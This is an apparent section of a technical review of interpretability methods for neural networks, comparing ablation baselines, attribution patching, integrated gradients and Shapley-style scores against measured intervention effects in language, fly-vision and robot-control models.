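Averaging over S can hide an interaction that changes sign. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) show in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one number per pair can mislead. They use a parity function of three bits, with random values replacing missing bits. The output depends only on all three bits together. Some interaction indices give every pair 0, while others give each pair a score of magnitude 1/4, although no two-way effect exists.

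Their alternative gives a range for each component, from its smallest contribution to any coalition (which Zheng and Raskutti propose as a test of redundancy) to its largest, along with its contribution when it joins alone. Redundancy is the contribution alone minus the smallest contribution, and synergy is the largest contribution minus the contribution alone. A backup in the OR gate has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, and a partner in the AND gate has the reverse.

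For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues report the largest positive and the largest negative value of Δ over all sets S. They ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the John-and-Mary circuit. Synergy was strongest (0.383, with redundancy of 0.003) in pairs that combined an induction head, which helps detect the repeated name, with a head that steers attention away from that name. This agrees with the negative excess damages that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Pairs of name movers had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), although Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant. Each of these figures is an extreme over 256 sets, so measurement noise tends to inflate both synergy and redundancy.

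Scoring pairs takes many more runs than patching single components. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and its MLP neurons form about 680 million. Measuring each pair once with everything else intact takes one run per pair, and an exact Shapley interaction index requires a run for every coalition. *SPEX* (2025) avoids listing all the interactions. It assumes that only a few matter and fits a model of those few to runs with random subsets removed. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), applied this approach to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned Llama model answered more history questions correctly when ProxySPEX chose which heads to remove than when an additive model did.

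A researcher who already knows part of a circuit can avoid pair scores. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect after removing a known set equals the sum of the head's interactions with every subset of that set, including interactions among three or more components. Two ablations per candidate head measure this sum, but they don't show which members of the set the head interacts with.

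## The baseline: what a component is compared with

Importance scores from both intervention and attribution depend on the value that replaces a component's activation, so a component has no single importance until that value is specified. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the clean prompt, 5 on average over a dataset and 2 in the reference run, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of activation. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the metric by 6, setting it to its mean lowers it by 1, and patching in the reference value lowers it by 4. Because the metric is linear, attribution patching computes all three effects exactly if it uses the same replacements.

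*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains part of the difference by splitting an activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts (5 and 1 in the example), while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

The replacement can also determine whether a component seems necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other. For example, suppose two components each add −½ to a total, and the model answers "no" whenever the total is negative. Setting either component to zero leaves −½, so the answer is still "no". But if each component contributes +1 on the opposite prompt, patching in that value for either one brings the total to +½ and flips the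 answer. Patching has this effect because it changes the total by 1½, while setting a component to zero changes it by only ½. The two components don't interact, so this is not a case of redundancy.

### What each replacement removes

The main options are as follows. Counterfactual ablation is another name for the noising patch from a matched reference prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it can leak or break |
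|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole output, including any constant part | Zero may be a value the component never takes |
| Mean | Average over a dataset | Whatever varies between prompts | The average may never occur, and a poorly chosen dataset can reveal the prompt |
| Resampled | Activation on another, random prompt | Whatever varies between prompts | Inserts false information from the other prompt |
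| Counterfactual | Activation on a matched reference prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | Keeps what the prompts share and inserts the reference prompt's information |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Whatever varies between prompts | Needs training, and may produce the behaviour by an unusual route |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt. *Spoofing* adds wrong information, so that later components respond as if to a different prompt or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using only one component. If the component's information is removed, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of ½, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the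 component instead carries its activation from an input with the other label, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite.

Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. Their optimal ablation replaces the activation of component n with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, n ← a), M(X))],

where M(X) is here the intact model's prediction for prompt X, and L is the KL divergence between this prediction and the ablated model's. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. Such a replacement may be random, but its expected loss is then an average over the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since the optimal constant carries no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss from zero, mean or resampled ablation entirely to spoofing.

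The comparison covered the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. In the counterfactual prompts, random names replaced the original ones.

| Ablation | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
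| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

By this account, spoofing makes up about nine-tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but the average loss under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation. The two methods must therefore differ greatly for some of the components with the largest effects.

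Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without information from a component, so a head that has the same output on every prompt in the task gets a score of zero, even if the model would fail without that output. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components have no neutral value, and that a trained constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used optimal ablation to check whether circuits reproduce a model's answers, including its errors. Optimal ablation improved the agreement for some circuits that complete Python documentation, but large gaps remained on the John-and-Mary task.

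The mean is the best constant to replace an activation with if later computation is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found neurons whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero, so the mean can be a value the neuron rarely takes. They propose using the most common value instead. When they replaced a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. It fell to between 18% and 27% with activations from other inputs, as expected if these introduce false information. The ranking of the first three baselines varied between models.

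A mean baseline can also leak information about an individual prompt. If only one prompt in a dataset is long enough to reach a certain position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own activation, so ablating with it changes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), points out that counterfactual ablation has the advantage of replacing a component's value with one the component really takes on some input. But the reference prompt largely defines the task. If the reference prompt replaces a name with a random one, the patch tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name. Preferring the right name to the other name in the sentence may involve different components.

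### When the choice matters less

If a component's mean activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on the units most responsive to grammar. The drops in accuracy from the two ablations had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five families of language models whose mean activations are almost zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activations are often further from zero.

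The same component can also rank as most important whichever replacement is used. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for recalling facts under zero, mean and swapped activations. Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads with four kinds of replacement. The AUC of their method stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, while that of single ablations ranged from 0.603 to 0.753.

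Circuits are more fragile, because testing one requires replacing most of the network at once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by counterfactual ablation and then tested some of them with mean ablation. Two circuits for completing Python documentation, in different models, scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92.

### Every connection in a model of fly vision

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much the baseline matters in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision that is small enough that every connection can be ablated separately. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, and its developers trained the remaining parameters to estimate motion in video. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types. All the connections from one cell type to another share a strength parameter, which gives 604 connection classes, and Dhawan treats each class as one connection.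 The experiments used ten trained versions of the network.

Dhawan studied two behaviours. The first is measured by how strongly the network's motion estimate points in the true direction of a moving striped pattern. In the second, the stripes also swap brightness at each step, which reverses the estimate, and the metric is the strength of this reversed estimate. The second metric is at most about 2% of the first in six of the ten networks, so effects expressed relative to it are less reliable.

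For each connection in turn, Dhawan replaced the current it carries with one of three alternatives:

- nothing (zero);
- its average over six other movies, in which the patterns move in different directions (held-out mean);
- its current, frame by frame, on the stimulus for the other behaviour (counterfactual).

The effect is the fraction of the clean metric that disappears. Even these exact measurements depend on the replacement used. On average, only 6.6 connections ranked in the top 20 by effect under all three replacements for the first behaviour, and 5.3 for the second.

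Dhawan then computed attribution scores. The first-order score for setting connection j to zero is its strength times the gradient, wⱼ · ∂M/∂wⱼ. If a current rⱼ takes the connection's place, the score becomes

wⱼ · ∂M/∂wⱼ − (∂M/∂x) · rⱼ,

where x is the input to the receiving neurons. The second term accounts for the current that the replacement puts back. The integrated gradients score uses a joint path, on which all 604 strengths grow together from zero while the replacement currents fade out.

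In the table, the AUC measures how well each score separates the true top 20 connections from the other 584.

| Method | Replacement in the score | Replacement in the intervention | Spearman, first behaviour | Spearman, second behaviour | AUC | Top-20 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| First-order | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
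| First-order | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| First-order | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| First-order | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
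| Integrated gradients | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

The first-order score for zeroing estimates the effect of zeroing well, but it has almost no correlation with the effect of substituting a mean. Adding the term for the replacement current raises the average correlation from 0.126 to 0.872. The gap is nearly as large among the 100 most important connections (0.132 against 0.783), so connections with negligible effects don't explain it.

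Yet the AUC is above 0.91 in every row. This is possible partly because a score that separates the top 20 from the rest perfectly, but orders each group at random, has an expected Spearman correlation of only about 0.10.

The scores for different replacements also share a gradient. Suppose the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of current through a connection, which carries 4 units on the test stimulus and 6 on average. Zeroing the connection lowers the metric by 2, while substituting the mean raises it by 1. If the slope were 0.01, neither replacement would change the metric much. The score for zeroing therefore marks the connection as influential, but gets the size and sign of the mean's effect wrong. This probably explains much of Dhawan's result. Even so, a high AUC is a lenient standard when only 20 of 604 connections count as important, and the best score in the table still missed about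 seven of the 20.

### Why the simpler score did better

With matching replacements, the first-order score had a higher Spearman correlation than integrated gradients in all six comparisons, probably because integrated gradients used a joint path. Dhawan's interventions change one connection while the other 603 keep their trained strengths, and the first-order score uses the gradient at those trained strengths. Joint-path integrated gradients average the gradient over networks in which every connection is weaker.

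A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let a signal pass through five connections in a row and let a separate connection add half of its own strength to the output, so that

M = w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅ + 0.5u,

with all strengths equal to 1. Zeroing any connection in the chain lowers M by 1, and zeroing the separate connection lowers it by 0.5. The first-order scores are also 1 and 0.5. On the joint path, each connection in the chain gets ∫₀¹ t⁴ dt = 0.2, because the five share the credit for the signal, and the separate connection gets 0.5. Signals in flyvis also pass through several connections between the eye and the output, so joint-path scores probably divide credit in a similar way.

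A single-component path would avoid this problem, but it takes many more runs than the intervention itself.

### Top-ranked connections and leaking means

Knowing the effect of each connection accurately did not lead to a small circuit. Dhawan kept a set of connections, zeroed the rest, and counted how many of eight test clips still produced roughly the same direction and strength of motion as in the full network. A greedy search, which adds one connection at a time, never reached six clips within 60 connections in any of the ten networks. Adding connections in order of their true single effects required a median of 320 connections to reach six clips. Integrated gradients also required 320, and the first-order score required all 604, even though it estimated single effects better than integrated gradients did.

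When Dhawan replaced the other connections with their mean currents on the test clip itself, those means supplied information about the stimulus because they differ from clip to clip. The search appeared to succeed in 16 of 20 cases, reaching six clips with a median of 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from the fly's photoreceptors to the output, so they could not have carried the stimulus.

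The same leak produced a false pattern in the attribution results. Inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed and 63% of those that the first-order score missed, which suggested that both methods were more likely to miss inhibitory connections. With held-out means and matching scores, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections, which was 43% to 46%. Dhawan therefore recommends computing means on inputs other than the ones being tested.

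These results come from one unusual architecture, and language models may behave differently.

### Activations that never occur

A common objection to interventions is that they put a network into states that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They prove that patching can leave the natural region for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They also measured such shifts in real models with three common intervention methods.

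The shift is harmless if moving the activation in that direction has no effect on later layers. It can mislead if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In one example, a network labels an input A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on all natural inputs of classes A and B. One B input has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The label changes to A, as the researcher hoped, but only because the third unit is now at 0.5, which never happens on a natural A input.

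The same objection applies to every intermediate point on the path used by integrated gradients. In a test on a language model's input embeddings, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that points near a zero baseline were unlike natural inputs and had such large gradients that they dominated the integral. Normalisation is one likely cause of the large gradients, because shrinking a vector to 1% of its size makes the derivatives of normalisation 100 times larger.

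Strange behaviour between the two ends of a single-component path can't change the component's total score. On a joint path, however, the intermediate points determine how the total is divided among the components. The objection therefore applies more strongly to joint-path scores than to a patch, which uses only the end point.

Li and Janson reply that requiring natural states is too strict for internal components. The other neurons in a layer often determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to that neuron creates an unnatural combination. Such a combination does no harm if later components respond to it as they would have to a natural one. The requirement is also too weak, because a natural activation from another prompt can still spoof the model. On this view, a replacement should be judged by whether it inserts false information, which optimal ablation reduces but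 can't always eliminate.

Another reply is to train the model to treat a particular baseline as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for input tokens, with a model that learns to fill in masked words. Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, would have a similar effect for internal components. But Li and Janson point out that retraining changes the model one set out to study, and that dropout makes the model more likely to spread the same computation over many components.

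Researchers can also check how much of an effect is specific to the component. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation with other changes of the same size at the same place. If an arbitrary change does as much damage, the ablation is weak evidence about what the component contributes. Grant and colleagues instead try to keep patched activations close to natural ones. They train a method to find the directions to patch, and add a penalty to the training for this purpose. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

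### Build the score for the intervention

Results like Dhawan's for fly vision also appear in language models. Mueller and colleagues computed edge attribution patching scores with counterfactual, mean and optimal replacements, then tested all the resulting circuits by counterfactual ablation. They measured the gap between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. For GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, the gap was 0.03 with counterfactual scores, 0.29 with mean scores and 0.30 with optimal ones. Counterfactual scores beat mean scores in all 11 combinations of language model and task, though sometimes only narrowly.

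This doesn't make counterfactual scores better in general. Mueller and colleagues also used a small model whose circuit they already knew, so they could check the scores against the correct edges without ablating anything. The counterfactual scores did slightly worse there, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for mean replacements and 0.77 for optimal ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also reports that gradient methods that do well under counterfactual ablation do much worse when the test sets components to zero.

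An attribution score should use the same replacement values as the intervention it is meant to predict, and it should change the same components. Dhawan's joint-path scores used the right replacement currents but were less accurate because they changed 604 connections, while the intervention changed only one.

Matching attribution patching to a different replacement takes almost no extra computation, because only the change in activation differs. One backward pass gives the neuron at the start of this section scores of −6 for zero ablation, −1 for mean ablation and −4 for the patch. Integrated gradients need a new set of runs for each baseline, because the path changes too.

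## Scoring token positions

Scoring the positions in a text can show which prompt tokens affect the output, where a particular component acts, or, if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which steps lead to the answer. A position can matter in one of these senses but not another. For example, the Barcelona and Beijing prompts end in the same colon, so swapping tokens between them gives the colon a score of zero. But the model computes its prediction at the colon's position, so any head that writes directly to the answer has to act there.

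### Integrated gradients over embeddings

To score tokens, researchers apply integrated gradients to the token embeddings, moving all of them together from their baselines. Each token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates.

The baseline can use a counterfactual token. If the Beijing prompt is the baseline for the Barcelona prompt, every token except the city has the same embedding in both and scores zero, so the city gets the whole difference of 6 − (−5) = 11. Two forward passes also give this number. Integrated gradients adds information only when the prompts differ at several positions.

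Without a matched prompt, the baseline must be a vector that represents a missing token. The usual choices are zero, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the embedding of the mask token that some models learn to replace with a word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in integrated gradients scores and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token over padding because training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also recommends the mask token. At a length of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for a baseline of masks and 1.12 for one of padding. A baseline output near zero is convenient because the scores then add up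 to roughly the output for the real input, but it doesn't prove that the model treats the baseline as missing information.

Most current language models predict the next token and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that such models never learn to treat zero or padding as an absence. The paper's own model learns to fill in masks, and the paper describes the path from the mask to the word as made of states that occurred in training. That seems true only of the path's two ends, because training doesn't include blends of a mask and a word.

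Points between two embeddings generally don't correspond to any token. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. The gradients then come from inputs closer to those the model was trained on, but the path to "Barcelona" may run through unrelated words, and there is no principled way to choose them. As with components, the choice of path matters only when several tokens change.

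### Deleting, masking and swapping tokens

Intervening on a token also requires choosing what to replace it with. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "was" leaves an ungrammatical one. Both deletions may change the output a lot, but for different reasons. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations insert a baseline token instead to keep the length stable, and advises comparing methods only when they use the same operation.

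Another option, attention masking, leaves the token in place and stops other positions from attending to it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* compared masking with five replacements in a vision-language model that answers questions about images. It applied each method to the whole image and measured the KL divergence between the resulting answers and those the model gives to the text alone. The divergence was 0.37 with masking, 1.38 with an average embedding, 1.45 with a padding embedding, and between 2.72 and 3.27 with a black image (which the model still responds to as an image), a grey image or a blurred one.

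*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of an intervention among the tokens. The intervention replaces all the context tokens with the end-of-sequence token and keeps the model's response fixed, and the effect is the change in the response's log probability. To divide this change, the method uses a modified backward pass, which replaces the slope at one point, f′(a), used in ordinary backpropagation, with the slope between the two runs, Δh/Δa. For M(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² between 0 and 1, the slope between the runs is 1, so the method accounts for the full change even though the curve is flat at x = 1. When both factors in a product change, the method splits their interaction equally between them.

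Each token's score is its share of the joint change, and this share can differ from the effect of replacing that token alone. Like DeepSHAP, the method works through the network one operation at a time, so its scores also depend on how the operations are arranged.

Liang and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring tokens first and tracking how quickly the response became less likely. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace ranked first among seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, its area under the curve was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method (lower is better). The other three tasks all require the model to look up several keys at once.

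### One component at many positions

Attribution patching gives each component or edge a separate score at every position, and researchers often add these scores up. The sum is a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching the component at every position at once, but we can't tell from it whether there is any position where the component matters.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that summing an edge's scores across token positions misleads. First, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Direct and indirect effects can also cancel at a single position, but this cancellation comes only from the summing. Second, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both, even though 2 is the highest single score.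 The sum also combines different roles into one number, for example when a head copies a name at one position and tracks punctuation at the others.

To see how often this happens, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task in different ways. Taking absolute values before summing over positions instead of after changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of prompts with the same method changed only 3.9%. Replacing the sum with the largest absolute score across positions changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples. The choice of method therefore matters, but these figures don't show which ranking is better.

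Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives the graph a separate node for each component at each position. Edges within a position get the usual edge attribution patching score. Information crosses between positions only through attention, so the method also scores each query, key and value vector that a head uses:

1. Replace one vector, such as the key at the city's position, with its reference value.
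2. Recompute the head's attention weights and output exactly.
3. Multiply the change in the output by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output.

For queries and keys, AtP* uses this same fix for saturated attention. A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the gradient step gives the same result whether it starts from the weights or from the output.

With token positions included, GPT-2 small's graph has about 590,000 edges on an average John-and-Mary prompt, 18 times as many as without them. The circuit search starts from the output at the last position and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit. It then drops any node with no path back to the input.

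### Prompts of different lengths

Position 5 may hold a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so scores can't simply be averaged by position. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into a set of labelled spans, which they call a schema. In sentences about how long something lasted, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span. The score between two spans is the sum of all token-level edge scores between them, averaged over the prompts.

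This brings back some of the original problem, since opposite scores can still cancel within a span or between prompts. Narrow spans reduce this problem. In the year-completion task, the better schemas separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, while a schema that put all four in one span gave less faithful small circuits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote that weaker schema from the example prompts alone. When Haklay and colleagues also told it which tokens had large gradient scores, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the John-and-Mary prompts into two sets by which name comes first.

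The tests covered three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 for testing it. Faithfulness meant how often the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. Circuits with positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without them, and on the year task they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted. A circuit without positions must include each of its edges at every position, so on a 12-token prompt one edge counts about 12 times even if it is useful at only one position. But leaving out the other positions also helps anyone who wants to know where the computation happens.

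### Groups of tokens as players

A long prompt has too many tokens for Shapley values to be practical, so researchers group them. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) study worked examples that show a model how to solve mathematics problems, treating each mathematical expression in the examples as a player. A coalition keeps some expressions and removes the others, but always leaves the surrounding words in place. For each expression and each coalition size, the method samples up to m coalitions and measures the effect of adding the expression. With 20 expressions and m = 5, this takes at most 3,680 runs, compared with about a million for exact values.

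The value of a coalition is the average log probability of the answer's tokens if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. As printed, this formula gives wrong answers a higher value than correct ones, because log probabilities are never positive. For example, a correct answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a value of −0.105. The paper also calls these numbers logits, so the code may use a different formula.

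Xin and colleagues then counted the expressions with positive average Shapley values and compared this count with the model's accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.51, 0.33 and 0.31 in three models, but ranged from −0.63 to 0.82 across individual tests. These results weakly support the scores of particular expressions, and testing those scores would require removing the expressions.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* treats question tokens and blocks of image patches as players, and removes those outside the coalition by masking attention. The value of a coalition is how much closer it moves the model's answer to the one the model would give without the image. A positive Shapley value marks a token that pushes the model towards answering from the text alone. The study combines these values into one bias score per question. Across nine models, the score distinguished wrong answers from right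 ones with an AUC of 0.835 on images that contradict common sense, such as bananas that aren't yellow.

The level of this bias score depended on how tokens were removed, but each of the five replacements gave a ranking of questions by bias that had a correlation of at least 0.947 with the ranking under attention masking. This doesn't show that token rankings within a question agree as closely.

Some Shapley scores for tokens don't require removing any tokens. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, define a coalition's value as the sum of its tokens' attention weights, each multiplied by a gradient. A token adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is just its own gradient-weighted attention.

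### Steps of written reasoning

For instructions or reasoning, the natural players are whole steps. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the steps in an AI agent's instructions by keeping chosen steps in their original order and measuring how well the agent performs. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses only the two extremes of such a game. It tests each step by removing it alone and by keeping it alone, which takes 2n runs for n steps.

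Removing a single step often has little effect because reasoning repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) abandoned single-step removal because the model could recover the answer from other steps. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model that predicts each step's log probability based on which earlier steps are present. With single removals and no penalty on the coefficients, the fitted coefficients equal the removal effects, so they also understate the importance of repeated steps. A second version also removes random pairs of steps.

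Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) use integrated gradients with a padding baseline in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*. They add up the absolute scores of a segment's tokens and divide by the square root of its length. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but completeness no longer holds. Between 30% and 40% of segments accounted for 80% of the total score. To check the scores, they gave the model one more segment at a time and made it answer after each. Segments with high scores, except those whose token scores nearly all had the same sign, raised the probability of a correct answer more than the others did.

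Wang and colleagues say that integrated gradients captures indirect influence. It gives credit to steps that repeat each other, as it does to both inputs of an OR gate. But it gives an early plan no credit for leading the model to write the later steps, because the tokens in those steps are inputs with their own scores. Removing the plan from the finished text also misses this influence. Measuring it requires having the model write the rest again after the plan is removed.

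In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) generate 50 new continuations from each point in a response to estimate the probability of reaching the original answer. A step's importance is the change it makes in this probability. In one geometry problem, noticing a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier, similar-sounding remark had no effect.

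This measure is closely related to the Shapley value. *SPRM* (2026) proves that if steps can join only in the order the model wrote them, a step's Shapley-style credit is the value of the text through that step minus the value of the text before it. This is the score that Du and colleagues estimate when the value is the probability of the answer. The scores are complete, because each step's starting value is the previous step's ending value, but they aren't symmetric.

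For example, suppose step 2 repeats step 1, and the probability of the final answer is 0.3 before any reasoning, 0.9 after step 1, 0.9 after step 2 and 1 after step 3. The scores are 0.6, 0 and 0.1. Removing step 1 from the finished text might change nothing, because step 2 is still there. Shapley values over all subsets would give steps 1 and 2 equal credit if they are interchangeable.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared integrated gradients with causal intervention on the same text. They trained a small network to edit the residual stream at every position so that the model's predictions over a fixed response match those it would make with a suggestion added to or removed from the prompt. They scored the edits by integrated gradients, then removed some of them one at a time to measure their effects. The median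 Spearman correlation between score and effect was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when edits were scored by size alone. Each correlation covers only ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random, which probably makes the agreement look better than it would over all positions. The integrated gradients path also adds all the edits together, while the test removes only one at a time.

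Even two causal interventions can rank the same sentences differently. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 responses to mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. When they interrupted the model and forced it to answer, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue from each point, and compared continuations that kept a sentence with those that replaced it with one of different meaning, plans and changes of direction had more effect. A calculation that the answer depends on may score low in this second test because the plan before it made it almost inevitable.

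They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence, with the text held fixed. These effects had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.20 with the effects from resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise explains some of the disagreement, but blocking attention measures mostly direct influence, while resampling also captures the effects of whatever the sentence leads the model to write.

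## How closely attribution rankings match intervention results

Published correlations between attribution scores and measured intervention effects range from above 0.99 to below −0.4. Some of the low correlations arise because the scores are inaccurate, and others only because the scores measure something other than the intervention's effect.

### Attribution patching in two robot-control models

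In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi compare attribution patching with real patches on the same metric. They use two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action module, generates the movement. The action module starts from random noise and predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noise to produce a movement. The metric is the squared difference between this velocity and the one that leads to the movement in a recorded demonstration.

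Wulff and Cangelosi sampled 10,000 time steps from recordings of ten tasks and altered only the instruction, in five ways:

- synonyms ("mug" becomes "cup");
- more general terms ("mug" becomes "drinking vessel");
- reversed directions ("left" becomes "right");
- objects that aren't in the scene, such as a trombone, in place of the real ones;
- an empty instruction.

Their formulas describe denoising, so each patch writes the clean activation of one action-module layer into the run with the altered instruction.

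The attribution scores ranked the patching effects almost perfectly in GR00T N1.7 (Spearman correlation 0.972), but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.097, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each data point seems to be one layer under one kind of alteration. The reported p-values correspond to about 98 points for GR00T N1.7 and 63 for π0.5. Those totals would fit 14 and 9 layers under seven kinds of alteration, if synonyms and general terms are each counted separately for nouns and verbs. The 0.972 therefore reflects differences between kinds of alteration as well as between layers. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the attribution scores to choose which layers to patch, so they may have left out important layers with low scores.

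Reversed directions caused the largest errors in π0.5. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching predicted changes of 0.0002 to 0.0013 in the metric, while real patches changed it by about −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates therefore had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Under the paper's formulas, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation makes the predicted movement more accurate, which is expected if these layers carry the direction. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251 (p = 0.07), so they explain only part of the failure.

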